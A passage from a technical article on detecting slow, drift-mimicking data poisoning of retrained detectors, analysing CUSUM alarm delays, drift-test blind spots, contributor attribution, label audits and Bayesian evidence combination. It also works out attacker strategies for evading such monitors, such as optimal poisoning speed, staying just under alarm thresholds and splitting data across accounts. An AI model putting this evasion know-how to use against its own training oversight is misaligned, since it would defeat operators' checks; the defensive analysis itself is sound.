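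If q = 0.0025, natural drift typically moves the quantity by 0.05 per batch. With A = 1,000 batches, an attack that moves it by 0.04 per batch triggers the alarm after about 22 batches, at a displacement of 0.86. An attack at 0.02 per batch triggers it after about 86 batches, at a displacement of 1.7. Halving the speed quadruples the delay and doubles the displacement.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a line at ln A makes false alarms rarer than the operator asked for. For a process that the operator watches continuously, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact formulas, which in the present notation are

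A = (2q/v²)(eʰ − h − 1) and delay = (2q/v²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1).

With h set to give exactly A = 1,000, the attack at 0.04 lasts about 15 batches before the alarm and reaches 0.60, and the attack at 0.02 lasts about 43 batches and reaches 0.86. A standard correction for separate batches lowers the alarm line but leaves these delays almost unchanged.

The exact formulas also remove a false impression. According to the rough formula, displacement grows without limit as the attack slows down. But a test with A = 1,000 raises an alarm about every 1,000 batches even when nothing happens, and an extremely slow attack gets almost nowhere in that time. The paper proves that the attacker's best speed shrinks in proportion to 1/√A and that the resulting damage grows in proportion to √A. Working out the constants gives

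best speed ≈ 3.3 √(q/A) and largest average displacement ≈ 0.77 √(qA).

In the example these are 0.005 per batch and 1.2. Natural drift typically covers a distance of √(qA) in one false-alarm interval, so the attacker can get about three quarters as far.

The false-alarm interval therefore affects security as well as convenience. Lengthening it from 1,000 batches to 10,000 raises the attacker's best displacement from 1.2 to 3.8, and shortening it to 100 lowers the displacement to 0.38. The interval also has to suit the retraining schedule. A thousand batches is under three years for a detector retrained daily but 83 years for one retrained monthly, and few operators need false alarms to be that rare.

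### Which speed to tune for

The operator has to choose a speed v₀ for the formula before knowing the attacker's. If the true speed is v, the average evidence per batch is

(v₀/q)(v − v₀/2),

which is negative when v is below v₀/2. The attack then no longer makes the sum grow on average, and an alarm requires a lucky run of natural changes in the same direction.

The table gives the average number of batches until the alarm, with the displacement at that point in brackets. Every test has a false-alarm interval of 1,000 batches.

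| Attack speed | Test tuned to that speed | Test tuned to 0.04 | Test tuned to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 15 (0.60) | 15 (0.60) | 27 (1.08) |
| 0.02 | 43 (0.86) | 52 (1.05) | 56 (1.11) |
| 0.01 | 111 (1.11) | 177 (1.77) | 117 (1.17) |
| 0.005 | 243 (1.21) | 397 (1.99) | 243 (1.21) |
| 0.002 | 497 (0.99) | 682 (1.36) | 505 (1.01) |

The test tuned to 0.04 gets worse quickly as the attack's speed falls below half that value, though it doesn't fail abruptly at that point. At an eighth of the tuned speed, the attacker reaches a displacement of 2.0 before detection. Raising A to reduce false alarms makes the test much worse against these slow attacks, because the delay grows as a power of A below half the tuned speed but only with the logarithm of A above it. For an attack at 0.01, raising A to 10,000 increases the delay from 177 batches to about 645.

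The test tuned to 0.005, the attacker's best speed, keeps the average displacement near 1.2 or below at every speed in the table. It takes almost twice as long to catch the attack at 0.04, but the displacement there is still only 1.08. An operator who can run only one test and cares more about how far the model moves than how soon the alarm comes should tune it to the slow speed.

Several tests can run side by side, each tuned to a different speed, but their false alarms add up. Three tests with an interval of 1,000 batches each could together raise a false alarm every 333 batches. To be sure of keeping 1,000 overall, the operator has to set each to 3,000. The delay then rises from 15 batches to 18 at a speed of 0.04 and from 43 to 56 at 0.02. At 0.005 it rises from 243 to about 400, and the displacement goes from 1.2 to 2.0. (The same natural changes often set off more than one test, so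 the true cost is lower. A simulation on clean data would give the actual figure.)

An uneven split of the false alarms works better. Suppose a test tuned to 0.08 is allowed a tenth of them, or one per 10,000 batches, and the test tuned to 0.005 is allowed the rest. The first test catches an attack at 0.08 in about 7 batches, while the second would take about 13. The drawback is a small rise in the attacker's largest average displacement, from 1.21 to 1.28.

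Another approach estimates the speed from the data. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) lists several such methods, among them the generalised likelihood ratio. For the random walk, it compares the present value with every earlier one:

Gₜ = max over j < t of (mₜ − mⱼ)² / [2q(t − j)].

The denominator accounts for how far natural drift would typically have moved the quantity since round j. The operator no longer has to choose a speed, but making so many comparisons requires a higher alarm threshold.

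All these figures depend on q, which the operator has to estimate from past data. If an attack was under way when those data were collected, the estimate of q will be too high and the alarm line too lax, as in Khilar's monitor with poisoned calibration weeks. Natural drift may also be correlated from one batch to the next. For example, a new software library spreads for months, so an increase in one batch makes an increase in the next more likely. If neighbouring changes have a correlation of 0.3 that fades geometrically, the long-run variance is 1.3/0.7, or about 1.9, times q. Allowing for this nearly doubles the detection delay, but ignoring it causes many more false alarms than planned.

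### Fixed and rolling references when the data drifts

When the honest data drifts, a test against a fixed reference loses power as the reference ages. After n batches, the honest data has typically moved √(qn) from the reference, so the alarm threshold must rise accordingly.

Suppose the operator sets the line at three times that distance. An attack that moves 0.02 per batch crosses it after 56 batches, at a displacement of 1.1, if the reference was taken when the attack began. If the reference was already 200 batches old at that point, the attack crosses the line after 138 batches, at a displacement of 2.8.

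A rolling reference stays current, but the attack signal measured against it stops growing. Against the batch from j rounds ago, an attack produces a shift of vj and natural drift produces √(qj), a ratio of v√(j/q). Running the test for longer doesn't raise this ratio, so for it to reach 3, the reference must lag by at least 9q/v² batches. That is 56 batches for a speed of 0.02 and 900 for a speed of 0.005.

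CUSUM does not require choosing a lag. Each time the sum returns to 0, the current batch becomes the new reference, which stays fixed while the evidence grows. The reference therefore follows natural drift in quiet periods and stops following once a steady movement begins. It can still follow a drift that stays below half the speed the test is tuned to detect.

The undetectable changes that Hinder and colleagues identified, such as those that repeat once per window, all satisfy one condition. Let f(t) be the probability of some event at time t, for example that a file requests a certain permission. If data arrives at a steady rate, a drift is undetectable when, for every such event, f has the same average in both windows of every pair the scheme compares. To construct an example, they choose two distributions P and Q and a weight g(t) that varies over time but has the same average in both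 windows of every pair, and let the data follow g(t)P + (1 − g(t))Q.

For a finite stream, each comparison between two windows can be written as a row of weights, positive for the items in one window and negative for those in the other. Any pattern that varies over the stream but makes every weighted sum zero gives a drift that these comparisons cannot detect. An operator can run the same calculation on their own monitoring schedule to find the drifts it would miss.

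Adding up evidence doesn't remove these blind spots, because each comparison adds nothing to the sum. Combining different windows helps, because a drift must then meet the condition for every window to escape detection. In their experiments, a change that repeated every 100 items went undetected with a fixed reference of 100 items, where the smallest p-value mostly lay between 0.28 and 0.63. With a reference of 150 items, the p-value was practically zero. Schemes that update only once per chunk of data are even weaker, because any change can go undetected inside a chunk.

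### When the attacker knows the alarm line

The delays above assume a constant speed. An attacker who can calculate the current value of S can do better by pushing hard at first and then keeping S just below the alarm threshold. Detection rate can't be used to judge tests against such an attacker, because it's always zero.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a plot to replace it. The horizontal axis shows the average time between false alarms, and the vertical axis shows the most damage per unit of time that an undetected attacker can do. Each setting of a test gives one point on its curve, and the better test has the lower curve.

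Their tests compare a sensor reading with the prediction of a physical model. If a test checks each reading separately, the attacker can deviate from the prediction by the full alarm threshold every time. With CUSUM, the attacker can push the running sum up to the alarm threshold once, and after that can deviate only by the allowance per reading.

Tests on a water tank in a research plant compared checking each reading separately with CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time. The attacker under-reported the water level to make the tank overflow. Each curve in the results summarised 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. Separate checks prevented a spill only when their thresholds were so low that they caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented one with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. In an earlier attack on a pump, with both tests set to the same false-alarm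 probability, only CUSUM raised an alarm.

More accurate predictions also slowed the attack. When they attacked the plant's acidity control, they needed more than five minutes to drive the water to a harmful pH against their best model, and less than three against the two weaker ones. With enough time, the attack succeeded against all three models.

The same plot can be worked out for a retrained detector. If CUSUM adds up the changes Xₜ with an allowance k and has raised no alarm by round T, then the total movement satisfies

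m_T − m₀ ≤ H + kT,

because the sum can never be lower than the total of all the terms Xₜ − k. This limit holds whatever the natural drift does and however the attacker varies their speed. In the example with q = 0.0025, a test tuned to 0.02 has k = 0.01. The table compares it with a batch test on the changes, for an attack of 100 batches by someone who sees the honest data first.

| False-alarm interval (batches) | Batch test: most movement per batch | CUSUM: most movement per batch |
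|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.155 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.186 | 0.018 |

CUSUM reduces the possible movement about tenfold at the same rate of false alarms. For long attacks, a slower tuning gives a stronger guarantee. With A = 1,000, a test tuned to 0.04 allows movement of up to 0.30 + 0.02T over T batches, while one tuned to 0.005 allows up to 0.99 + 0.0025T. The second limit is lower for attacks longer than about 40 batches.

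These limits cover total movement, including natural drift. The attacker's share of the data sets a separate limit. The limits on total movement restart if the operator resets the sum after an alarm. The operator can't tell from the alarm alone what caused it, so dismissing it as natural drift can allow the attacker another H of movement.

### What the test adds up

A cumulative test can catch only an attack that shifts the quantity it adds up. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) used CUSUM to screen data for a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions so the robot can plan. The attacker could alter up to a tenth of the 5,000 recorded steps used to update the network. A setting, α, determined how much weight the attack gave to stealth.

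At each step, the screen measured how far the recorded outcome was from a clean model's prediction. It subtracted the typical size of that difference and an allowance, added up the remainders with CUSUM, and scored each trajectory by the highest value the sum reached. Hu and colleagues used clean trajectories to set the alarm threshold, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate.

They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a poisoned trajectory scores higher than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a task where a simulated robot arm pushes an object, the AUC was 0.864 at the most aggressive setting, and the screen caught 40% of poisoned trajectories with 6% false alarms. The AUC fell to 0.550 at a medium setting and 0.509 at the stealthy setting used in the main experiments. On a walking task, the AUC was 0.665 at the most aggressive setting and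 0.520 at the stealthy one, though with only ten trajectories of each kind.

The stealthy attacks also did less damage, lowering the robot's score by about 8% on the pushing task and 11% on the walking task.

The test probably failed because the attack kept the size of each alteration close to the clean model's normal error. Summing sizes then accumulates no evidence, even if the alterations all push the model the same way. A test that kept the direction of each error might do better, but Hu and colleagues didn't try one. They also poisoned only one update and restarted the sum for each trajectory of 100 or 500 steps, so the result applies to screening within one batch, not to evidence gathered over many rounds of retraining.

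Monitoring everything would slow detection, because each quantity would have to raise false alarms less often to keep the overall rate the same. The Windows detector that Acharya and Zhang attacked had 2,381 features. Watching each for increases and decreases takes 4,762 sums, and to keep the overall rate at one false alarm per 1,000 batches, each sum might have to average only one per 4,762,000 batches. In the rough formula, this raises ln A from 6.9 to 15.4 and the delay in detecting an attack at 0.04 per batch from 22 batches to 48.

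Tracking a few quantities tied directly to the detector's decisions makes better use of the same allowance. Sethi and Kantardzic tracked the share of inputs in the region where the classifier is uncertain. This needs no labels, and in their 2017 experiments it gave far fewer false alarms than tracking the features, with accuracy close to that of a fully labelled test. An attacker who keeps poison out of the uncertain region may avoid detection this way, so an operator could also track the average score that each new model gives to a fixed set of known malware.

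## Deciding whether a detected drift is an attack

When a cumulative test raises an alarm, the operator knows that the data has kept moving in one direction, but not why. The operator can identify an attack from the data alone only if it differs from every plausible natural drift. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from outside the data, such as who sent it and whether some event explains the change. Any of this evidence can mislead, and if attacks are rare, natural drift usually remains the more likely explanation after a single positive result.

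### A limit on every test of the data

Let P be the distribution of the whole stream under natural drift and Q its distribution under an attack. Any test comes down to a set R of streams for which the operator concludes that there is an attack. The false-alarm rate is P(R) and the miss rate is 1 − Q(R), so

false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [Q(R) − P(R)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, the largest value of Q(R) − P(R) over all sets R. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same stream. The bound holds for both a neural network and a comparison of two means, because each divides the possible streams into two sets.

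In the random walk from the last section, natural drift typically moves a quantity by 0.05 per batch and an attacker adds 0.02. After 15 batches the distance is 0.56, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.44. After 50 batches that minimum falls to 0.16.

More data helps in this example only because the natural drift has no preferred direction. A new software library that spreads for months could also move the quantity by 0.02 per batch. Such trends may be rare among all months, but they are much more common among the months that set off a drift alarm, which the operator has to judge. If a natural trend and an attack produce the same distribution of streams, the distance is 0 and the error rates add up to at least 1, so no test can do better than a coin toss.

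Imitating natural drift has a price, though, because the attacker can add items but not remove any. Let H be the distribution of one month's honest data and N the natural-looking distribution that the attacker wants the batch to have. With a poisoned share of ν, the attacker's own items must follow

A = [N − (1 − ν)H] / ν,

which is possible only if N(x) is at least (1 − ν)H(x) for every kind of item x. Suppose that in a natural drift a new library replaces an old one, whose share of apps falls from 50% to 40%. To imitate that fall, the attacker has to supply 20% of the batch. If honest developers still send 1,000 apps, that means 250 extra ones, and the operator may notice the volume.

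If a share ν of a batch is poisoned, the batch is at most ν from the honest data in total variation distance. So as long as the honest data doesn't change, an attacker who controls 5% of the stream cannot imitate a drift that eventually replaces 30% of it, however slowly they go. Imitating drift also limits how far the attacker can move the model, since items that look like ordinary new software are rarely the ones that would move it furthest.

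The bound applies only to the data the test uses. If the operator also records who sent each item, the attacker has to imitate that as well, and the distance between attack and natural drift cannot shrink.

### Whether a drift detector can learn the difference

Korycki and Krawczyk propose a drift detector that learns to ignore false drift while still following real drift. They divide attacks into *instance-based* poisoning, in which the attacker injects single corrupted items, and *concept-based* poisoning, in which the injected items form a coherent group that resembles a new distribution. In either case, items that look new also attract analysts' attention, so an attack can use up the labelling budget even if the analysts recognise every false item.

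Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with one layer for an item's features, a hidden layer, and a layer for its class. The network learns to compress items and rebuild them. If the rebuilt features are x̃ᵢ and the rebuilt class probabilities are ỹₖ, the reconstruction error is

R = √[Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ (yₖ − ỹₖ)²],

where yₖ is 1 for the item's class and 0 for the others. The detector averages R over batches of 25 to 100 items and fits a line to the recent averages. It then checks whether the slope at one batch helps to predict the slope at the next, and signals drift if it does not.

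Two additions are meant to make the network robust. The first limits how far items with unusually large errors can change the network's weights. The second adds two terms to the network's energy function, which assigns low values to likely combinations of features and classes:

½ Σᵢ gᵢ (vᵢ − ṽᵢ)² + ½ Σᵢ (ṽᵢ − b̃ᵢ)² / σ̃ᵢ².

Here vᵢ is the network's value for feature i, ṽᵢ is a value from a noise model with mean b̃ᵢ and standard deviation σ̃ᵢ, and gᵢ is a switch. When gᵢ is 0, the noise model accounts for the feature and the network does not learn from it.

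Korycki and Krawczyk compared the detector with five others, including EDDM, on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real. In one experiment they gave 5% to 25% of the items a random wrong label. In another they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 items each. They repeated both experiments with labels for only 5% to 30% of the items. The table gives the range of their robustness score over the 12 streams.

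| Attack | Labels available | Robust Boltzmann machine | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | All | 0.69 to 0.95 | 0.40 to 0.87 |
| False concepts | All | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.74 |
| Random label flips | 5% to 30% | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.28 to 0.77 |
| False concepts | 5% to 30% | 0.48 to 0.81 | 0.07 to 0.60 |

The new detector had the highest score on every stream, but the score is confusing. It is defined as the relative loss in accuracy, (M₀ − Mₗ)/M₀, where M₀ is the accuracy on clean data and Mₗ the accuracy at attack level l. A score of 0.95 would then mean the model had lost nearly all its accuracy, yet the tables rank the highest scores first. The new detector also comes first in the accuracy plots, so the tables probably show something like the share of accuracy kept. The published formula for the average divides by the number of attack levels twice, which would cap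 the score at 0.2. The ranking is probably right, but the size of the gaps is hard to interpret.

Neither experiment contains a slow, directed shift, because random flips push the model in no particular direction and each false concept arrives as a block. Both additions work against data that stands out, but a frog-boiling attacker keeps each step close to what the current model accepts. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that real drift becomes increasingly present as the stream goes on, whereas attacks may come periodically and usually make up a small part of the data. A frog-boiling attack that persists and grows would look like real drift by that standard.

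The score measures how well a classifier does when it relies on the drift detector, not how often the detector correctly tells an attack from a natural change. Limiting the influence of unusual items helped most against label flips, and the noise model helped most against false concepts. Without either addition, the network did only slightly better than the methods it was compared with.

Ordinary drift alarms are even less informative. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) trained five types of classifier on network traffic from internet-connected devices. They poisoned the training data by flipping labels or by adding noise of up to 10% of each feature's range, then checked whether alarms from the drift detector EDDM coincided with poisoned items. With flipped labels, no alarms coincided with poisoned items. With noise on 40% of the data, one model set off 24 alarms, one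 of which coincided with a poisoned item.

The lack of overlap between alarms and poisoned items is weaker evidence than it seems. In some runs every label was flipped, so any alarm during training would have coincided with a poisoned item. One model still raised ten alarms, none of which matched a poisoned item, which suggests that the alarms and the poison were in different parts of the data.

The number of alarms is a better guide to what EDDM can reveal. One type of decision tree set off 13 alarms both after clean training and after training with 40% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy was 94.2% both times, and its other scores match those of a model that puts everything in the largest class, so the poison probably had not changed its predictions. Another classifier went from no alarms after clean training to 15 after poisoned training. An operator who saw 13 alarms could not tell from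 the number whether anyone had poisoned the data, and Nwokoye and colleagues likewise conclude that a detected drift is not proof of poisoning.

A classifier can also learn from labelled examples of attacks. In *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks* (2011), Becker, Seibert and colleagues tried this on a network coordinate system, the kind on which Chan-Tin and colleagues had demonstrated frog-boiling. They trained decision trees on seven quantities derived from the median error that the computers reported: its current value, its change over one, two, three and four steps, and the difference between its last two one-step changes, with and without the sign. In simulation, the trees recognised about 98% of the moments under a frog-boiling attack, with about 2% false positives. The results were the same when the attack was ten, a hundred or a thousand times slower.

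That last result is a reason for doubt. An attack a thousand times slower should leave almost no trace in the same period. Each simulation was free of attack for the first 30% of the time and under attack for the rest. The computers were also still settling into their positions at the start, so the trees may have learned to tell early moments from late ones. Random cross-validation would not expose this, because it puts neighbouring moments from the same run into both the training set and the test set. A run with no attack would have been a useful control.

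The trees also needed plenty of normal data. When only 5% to 7.5% of a simulation was free of attack, they flagged 33% to 48% of the normal moments as attacks. The same attack sequences on real computers gave false-positive rates of 52% to 95%. Few operators of malware or fraud detectors have recordings of past frog-boiling attacks to train on, so most would have to simulate some and hope that the real attacker behaves similarly.

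A defence that recognises the drift from an attack may still weaken the detector. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava built such a defence for three standard anomaly detectors. It could identify attacks through the drift that the poisoned points caused, but the detectors then performed worse.

### Who sent the data and where it pushes

The cheapest outside evidence is often already in the logs. If contributor c sent n_c of the n items in a batch, with an average value of m_c, then the change in the batch mean since the previous batch divides exactly among the contributors:

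mₜ − mₜ₋₁ = Σ_c (n_c/n)(m_c − mₜ₋₁).

In the earlier example, an attacker raised the share of apps that request a certain permission from 10% to 12% by submitting 22 of 1,000 apps. Those 22 apps account for 0.022 × (1 − 0.10), or about two percentage points, which is the whole change. If they came from three accounts, the operator has a strong lead. If a new version of Android caused the rise, the apps contributing to it should come from many developers.

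An attacker can avoid this check by opening 22 accounts. The operator can then group contributors by account age, payment method or network address, and the attacker can respond by buying old accounts. Natural drift can be concentrated too, for example when one large publisher updates thirty apps in the same week. A company that buys its files from an intermediary may not know who uploaded them.

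Checking the direction of the drift takes little extra work. After each retraining, the operator can compare the old and new models' scores for each family in the fixed set of known malware. An attacker usually wants one kind of malware to pass, so a drop in one family's scores while the others stay level is more suspicious than a small drop across all families. The operator can use past updates to judge how large a drop is normal.

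When the operator checks many families, some will drop by chance. If the operator checks 50 and flags any change that natural drift would produce only 2% of the time, there is a 64% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the families vary independently. The check can also miss an attack meant to let through malware that nobody has collected yet. Legitimate software sometimes comes to resemble malware without any attack, for example when ordinary companies adopt a remote-control tool that criminals also use.

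### Whether the data follows the model

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three marks of adversarial drift: it changes only the malicious class, it depends on the deployed model, and it is meant to make that model perform worse. The paper considers malware that evades a model, not poison in its training data. The first mark does not carry over to poisoning, because clean-label poisoning often changes the benign class instead. The second does carry over when the attacker adjusts each batch after seeing what the last one achieved.

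Sethi and Kantardzic's method, Predict-Detect, uses two models trained on separate sets of features. One model gives the verdicts that users see while the other stays hidden, and the operator tracks how often the two disagree. Sethi and Kantardzic rank the features by how well each separates the classes, then assign them alternately to the two models so that both are reasonably accurate.

In a simple example with two features, legitimate items have the values (1, 1) and malicious ones have (0, 0). If the deployed model uses both features, an attacker can learn by trial and error that (1, 1) passes and then copy legitimate items perfectly. If it uses only the first feature, both (1, 0) and (1, 1) pass, and the attacker cannot learn from trials whether the second feature matters. An attacker who sends (1, 0) fools the deployed model but not a hidden model that uses the second feature. When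 the two models disagree more than usual, the operator has some items labeled to confirm the problem. On simulated attacks, the method needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

To use this against poisoning, the operator must not train the hidden model on the suspect data. If both models retrain on the same stream, the attacker can shift both. An attacker who starts from real legitimate programs will also match their hidden features without knowing what those features are. Natural drift in half of the features can also make the models disagree. In addition, the deployed model can't use any information in the hidden features.

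An operator can also test whether the data depends on the model by releasing new models at random times and checking whether the data changes afterwards. Suppose the data shifts back towards a suspected target after nine of ten releases. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, at least nine of the ten would be towards the target about 1% of the time. But honest developers also change programs that the model wrongly blocked, and ordinary malware authors change theirs to evade it. Such a result is therefore evidence that someone is reacting to the model, but not that they are poisoning it.

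The attacker can avoid the test by fixing the whole poisoning schedule in advance and ignoring the model. But the attacker then loses the feedback that makes slow attacks precise, and poison prepared in advance often failed in Kravchik and colleagues' transfer tests.

### Retraining without a suspect source

If one source looks suspicious, the operator can retrain a copy of the model without its data and see what changes. Let r₋c be the share of a malware family that the copy catches and r the share that the deployed model catches. The effect of source c is

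Δ_c = r₋c − r.

A large positive value means the source made the detector worse at catching that family. To judge whether the value is unusually large, the operator retrains the detector, say 100 times, each time removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the data. If dropping the source raises the catch rate from 80% to 93%, while no random removal changes it by more than one percentage point, the source almost certainly caused the loss. Because of the extra training runs, this method suits small models and short training windows best.

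If retraining without a source's data has a large effect, that does not establish that the source acted maliciously. An honest supplier may be the only one that sends a certain kind of software, so removing its data would also have a large effect. The method can also miss a guilty source. If two accounts cooperate and each sends enough poison to cause the drift alone, removing either one changes little. Testing all pairs of 200 sources would take 19,900 training runs, so the operator has to choose which sources to remove together.

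Poisoning can also persist after its source is removed if an earlier poisoned model labelled some of the other contributors' training data. The operator has to replace those labels too, or the copy will learn some of that model's mistakes.

### Trusted tests and audited labels

A *guarded test set* is a collection of inputs with trusted labels that the operator never trains on, never refreshes from the open feed without checking, and never reveals. Because the attacker cannot alter it, a drop in performance on it reflects a real decline in the detector. Building one takes expert time, and it needs enough samples of each family that matters. If a family makes up 1% of the malware in the set, the detector can stop recognising that family entirely while overall recall falls by only one point.

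The test set goes out of date as the world changes, so a falling score may reflect old inputs rather than poison. A steady score doesn't rule out poison, because the set may not include the attacker's target. Pang and colleagues also showed that poison can build up while test accuracy stays almost normal, until one further update makes it collapse.

In a *label audit*, experts relabel a random sample of the training data. If a fraction ν of the labels is false, the number of items they must check to find at least one false label with 95% probability is

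n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ν), or roughly 3/ν.

A random audit needs 59 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false label if 5% of the labels are false, and 299 items if 1% are. Where honest mistakes are common, one false label is weak evidence of an attack, so the audit has to compare the error rate with its usual level, which takes a larger sample. Audits cannot detect clean-label poisoning, and they also fail if the trick that fooled the original labeller fools the auditor.

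In some fields, the true labels arrive late. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains weeks later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, used 590,540 online transactions from 182 days to study how much an operator can learn while waiting. A model trained on the first 30 days scored the remaining transactions in five windows, while three monitors tracked its scores, the features and its uncertainty.

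When Solozobov added growing noise to three features, the monitors detected the change in all five windows. In another experiment, Solozobov left the features unchanged but relabelled a growing fraction of the fraud as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. The monitors did not detect this change in any window, and their readings were identical to those for clean data.

The second result was inevitable because the monitors use no labels and the model was not retrained on the false ones, so nothing the monitors measured had changed. The result is still a useful warning to anyone who relies on such monitors while waiting for labels. Once the labels arrive, a fall in the fraud rate from about 4% to 0.2% would be obvious, but a slow attacker would change far fewer labels.

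Delay also helps the attacker, because with monthly retraining and labels that take three months to settle, an operator may have trained on false labels several times before an audit could expose them. Solozobov points out that the evidence of the attack is then in the same labels the operator would normally treat as the truth. Auditing only the labels that arrive early does not fully solve this, because the frauds that customers notice quickly may differ from the rest.

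### Real-world causes and physical laws

Natural drift usually has a cause that someone can look up, such as a software release, a holiday or a change in regulations. Finding it takes an analyst who knows the field. But some such event happens every week, so an analyst who looks for an explanation after the fact will generally find one. An attacker can also wait for a large software release and attack then, so that the drift is attributed to the release.

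A stricter approach is to check what else the proposed cause would change. If a new version of Android led developers to request a permission, the rise should begin after the release and appear mainly in apps built for that version. It should also appear in a feed from another supplier that the attacker does not use. A failed prediction counts against the natural explanation, but even if all of them hold, an attacker may have added a little to a real trend. That case is the hardest because the natural cause accounts for most of the change.

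The strongest outside evidence is a law that the data must obey. In 2012, Seibert, Becker and colleagues used physical laws to defend network coordinates against frog-boiling, in *Securing Virtual Coordinates by Enforcing Physical Laws*. Their system, Newton, builds on an existing one called Vivaldi, in which each pair of computers acts as if a spring joined them. The spring's natural length is the measured travel time between the two, and the computers move until the forces balance. Newton's laws of motion then give three checks:

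- The average position of a random group of computers should stay at the origin, because the forces between them cancel out. Newton allows a deviation of 20 milliseconds.
- Computers that are close together should feel similar forces, so each can predict how its neighbours will move. Newton allows an error of 35 milliseconds.
- Forces should shrink as the system settles. Newton ignores any force that is much larger than the median.

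The first check works against frog-boiling because attackers cannot move the origin, however long they send false reports. In a simulation with 1,740 computers, 10% of them attackers, the average position drifted to about 20 milliseconds from the origin. The honest computers then identified the attackers and ignored them. Under the same attack, the average position drifted more than 100 milliseconds from the origin with a defence that learned normal behaviour from recent data. Newton kept its accuracy when the attacker controlled up to half the computers, but became less accurate at 60% and 70%.

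Real networks only approximate a system of springs, so the checks need tolerances, and tolerances let some false reports through. With a tolerance of 35 milliseconds, the second check caught 84% of malicious updates and discarded 11% of honest ones. A 10-millisecond tolerance would have caught 98% but discarded 57% of honest updates. Natural changes can also fail the checks. During a four-day run on the real internet, 12% of routes changed, and some of those changes briefly violated the third check.

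Seibert and colleagues also attacked their own system with full knowledge of its limits. Attackers on 30% of the computers stayed just inside each tolerance in turn, but could not increase the error significantly. The attackers then rotated slowly around the origin, which leaves the average position unchanged and can escape all three checks. This attack went undetected, but the checks allowed so little deviation that the damage was small. Accuracy fell slightly and positions became less stable, though still at least as stable as in Vivaldi without any attack.

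Industrial plants have similar laws. The volume of water in a tank can rise only by the difference between inflow and outflow, so if an attacker falsifies only the level sensor, its readings will contradict the flow meters. The tolerance again determines how much the attacker can do. If the flow is 100 litres a minute and the operator must allow for a 1% meter error, a discrepancy of 1 litre a minute can go unexplained. In a tank with a base of one square metre, that is 6 centimetres an hour. An attacker who also controls the flow meters can make all the readings agree, and a broken sensor violates the law without any attack.

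Most detectors have no such law to rely on. Physics doesn't determine how many apps request a permission or how customers spend their money, so operators of malware and fraud detectors have to combine weaker evidence.

### Combining the evidence

How much a positive check means depends on how common attacks are among drift alarms. Bayes' rule for odds is

odds of attack after the check = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate),

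where sensitivity is the probability that the check is positive when there is an attack. Suppose that 1% of drift alarms come from attacks, and that a check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of 10,000 alarms, 100 are attacks, and the check is positive for 90 of them. It is also positive for 495 of the 9,900 natural drifts. A positive result therefore means a 15% chance of attack (90 out of 585).

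If a second check with the same error rates also flags the drift, the chance that it is an attack rises to 77%, provided the two checks are independent. This means that when a drift is natural, a false positive on one check doesn't make a false positive on the other more likely, and the same is true of detections when the drift is an attack.

In practice, checks are rarely independent, because one natural event can trigger several of them. For example, when a large publisher releases thirty updated apps, the drift is concentrated in one contributor, and retraining without that contributor changes the model. Checks that use the same data or labels can also fail together. Solozobov points out that if the deployed model and the second model it is compared with were trained on the same biased data, they make the same mistakes and continue to agree.

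If half of the natural drifts that trigger the first check also trigger the second, instead of 5%, the second positive result multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the chance of an attack rises from 15% to 25%. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Share of drift alarms that are attacks | After one positive check | After two, independent | After two, with shared false positives |
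|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% | 3% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 25% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 78% |

The base rate of attacks matters as much as the checks, and operators usually have to guess it. A bank should probably assume a higher rate for its fraud filter than the operator of a vibration monitor on an isolated turbine, because criminals can make money by getting past the filter.

Sensitivity is also uncertain, because operators measure it on simulated attacks, while a real attacker may know about the check and plan around it. If attackers split their data over many accounts and this reduces the contributor check's sensitivity from 90% to 20%, a positive result multiplies the odds of an attack by 4 instead of 18. A negative result then lowers them only slightly, multiplying them by 0.84 (0.80/0.95).

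The overlap between two checks is easier to measure. The operator can run both on past drift alarms that turned out to have natural causes. With 200 such alarms and a false-positive rate of 5%, each check should be positive about 10 times. If the checks were independent, both would be positive on about one alarm in 400, so five shared positives would be a clear sign of dependence. Checks with different weaknesses should overlap less. For example, a large publisher can trigger the contributor check but should not trigger a label audit. The estimate depends on the operator having identified the natural causes correctly, because a positive result on an attack mistaken for natural drift would be counted as a false positive.

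## Setting the retraining rules and responding to a suspected attack

An operator can rarely be sure that drift is an attack, so the retraining rules have to limit the damage before anyone knows whether it is one. Most rules that slow an attacker also make the detector slower to adapt to real change.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose the training window covers W months and the attacker supplies a share ν of all new data. After m months, poison makes up νm/W of the window. If a new kind of legitimate software makes up a share s of the new data, it fills sm/W of the window over the same period. A longer window slows the growth of both shares by the same factor, so changing the window length alone can't reduce the poison relative to the new legitimate data.

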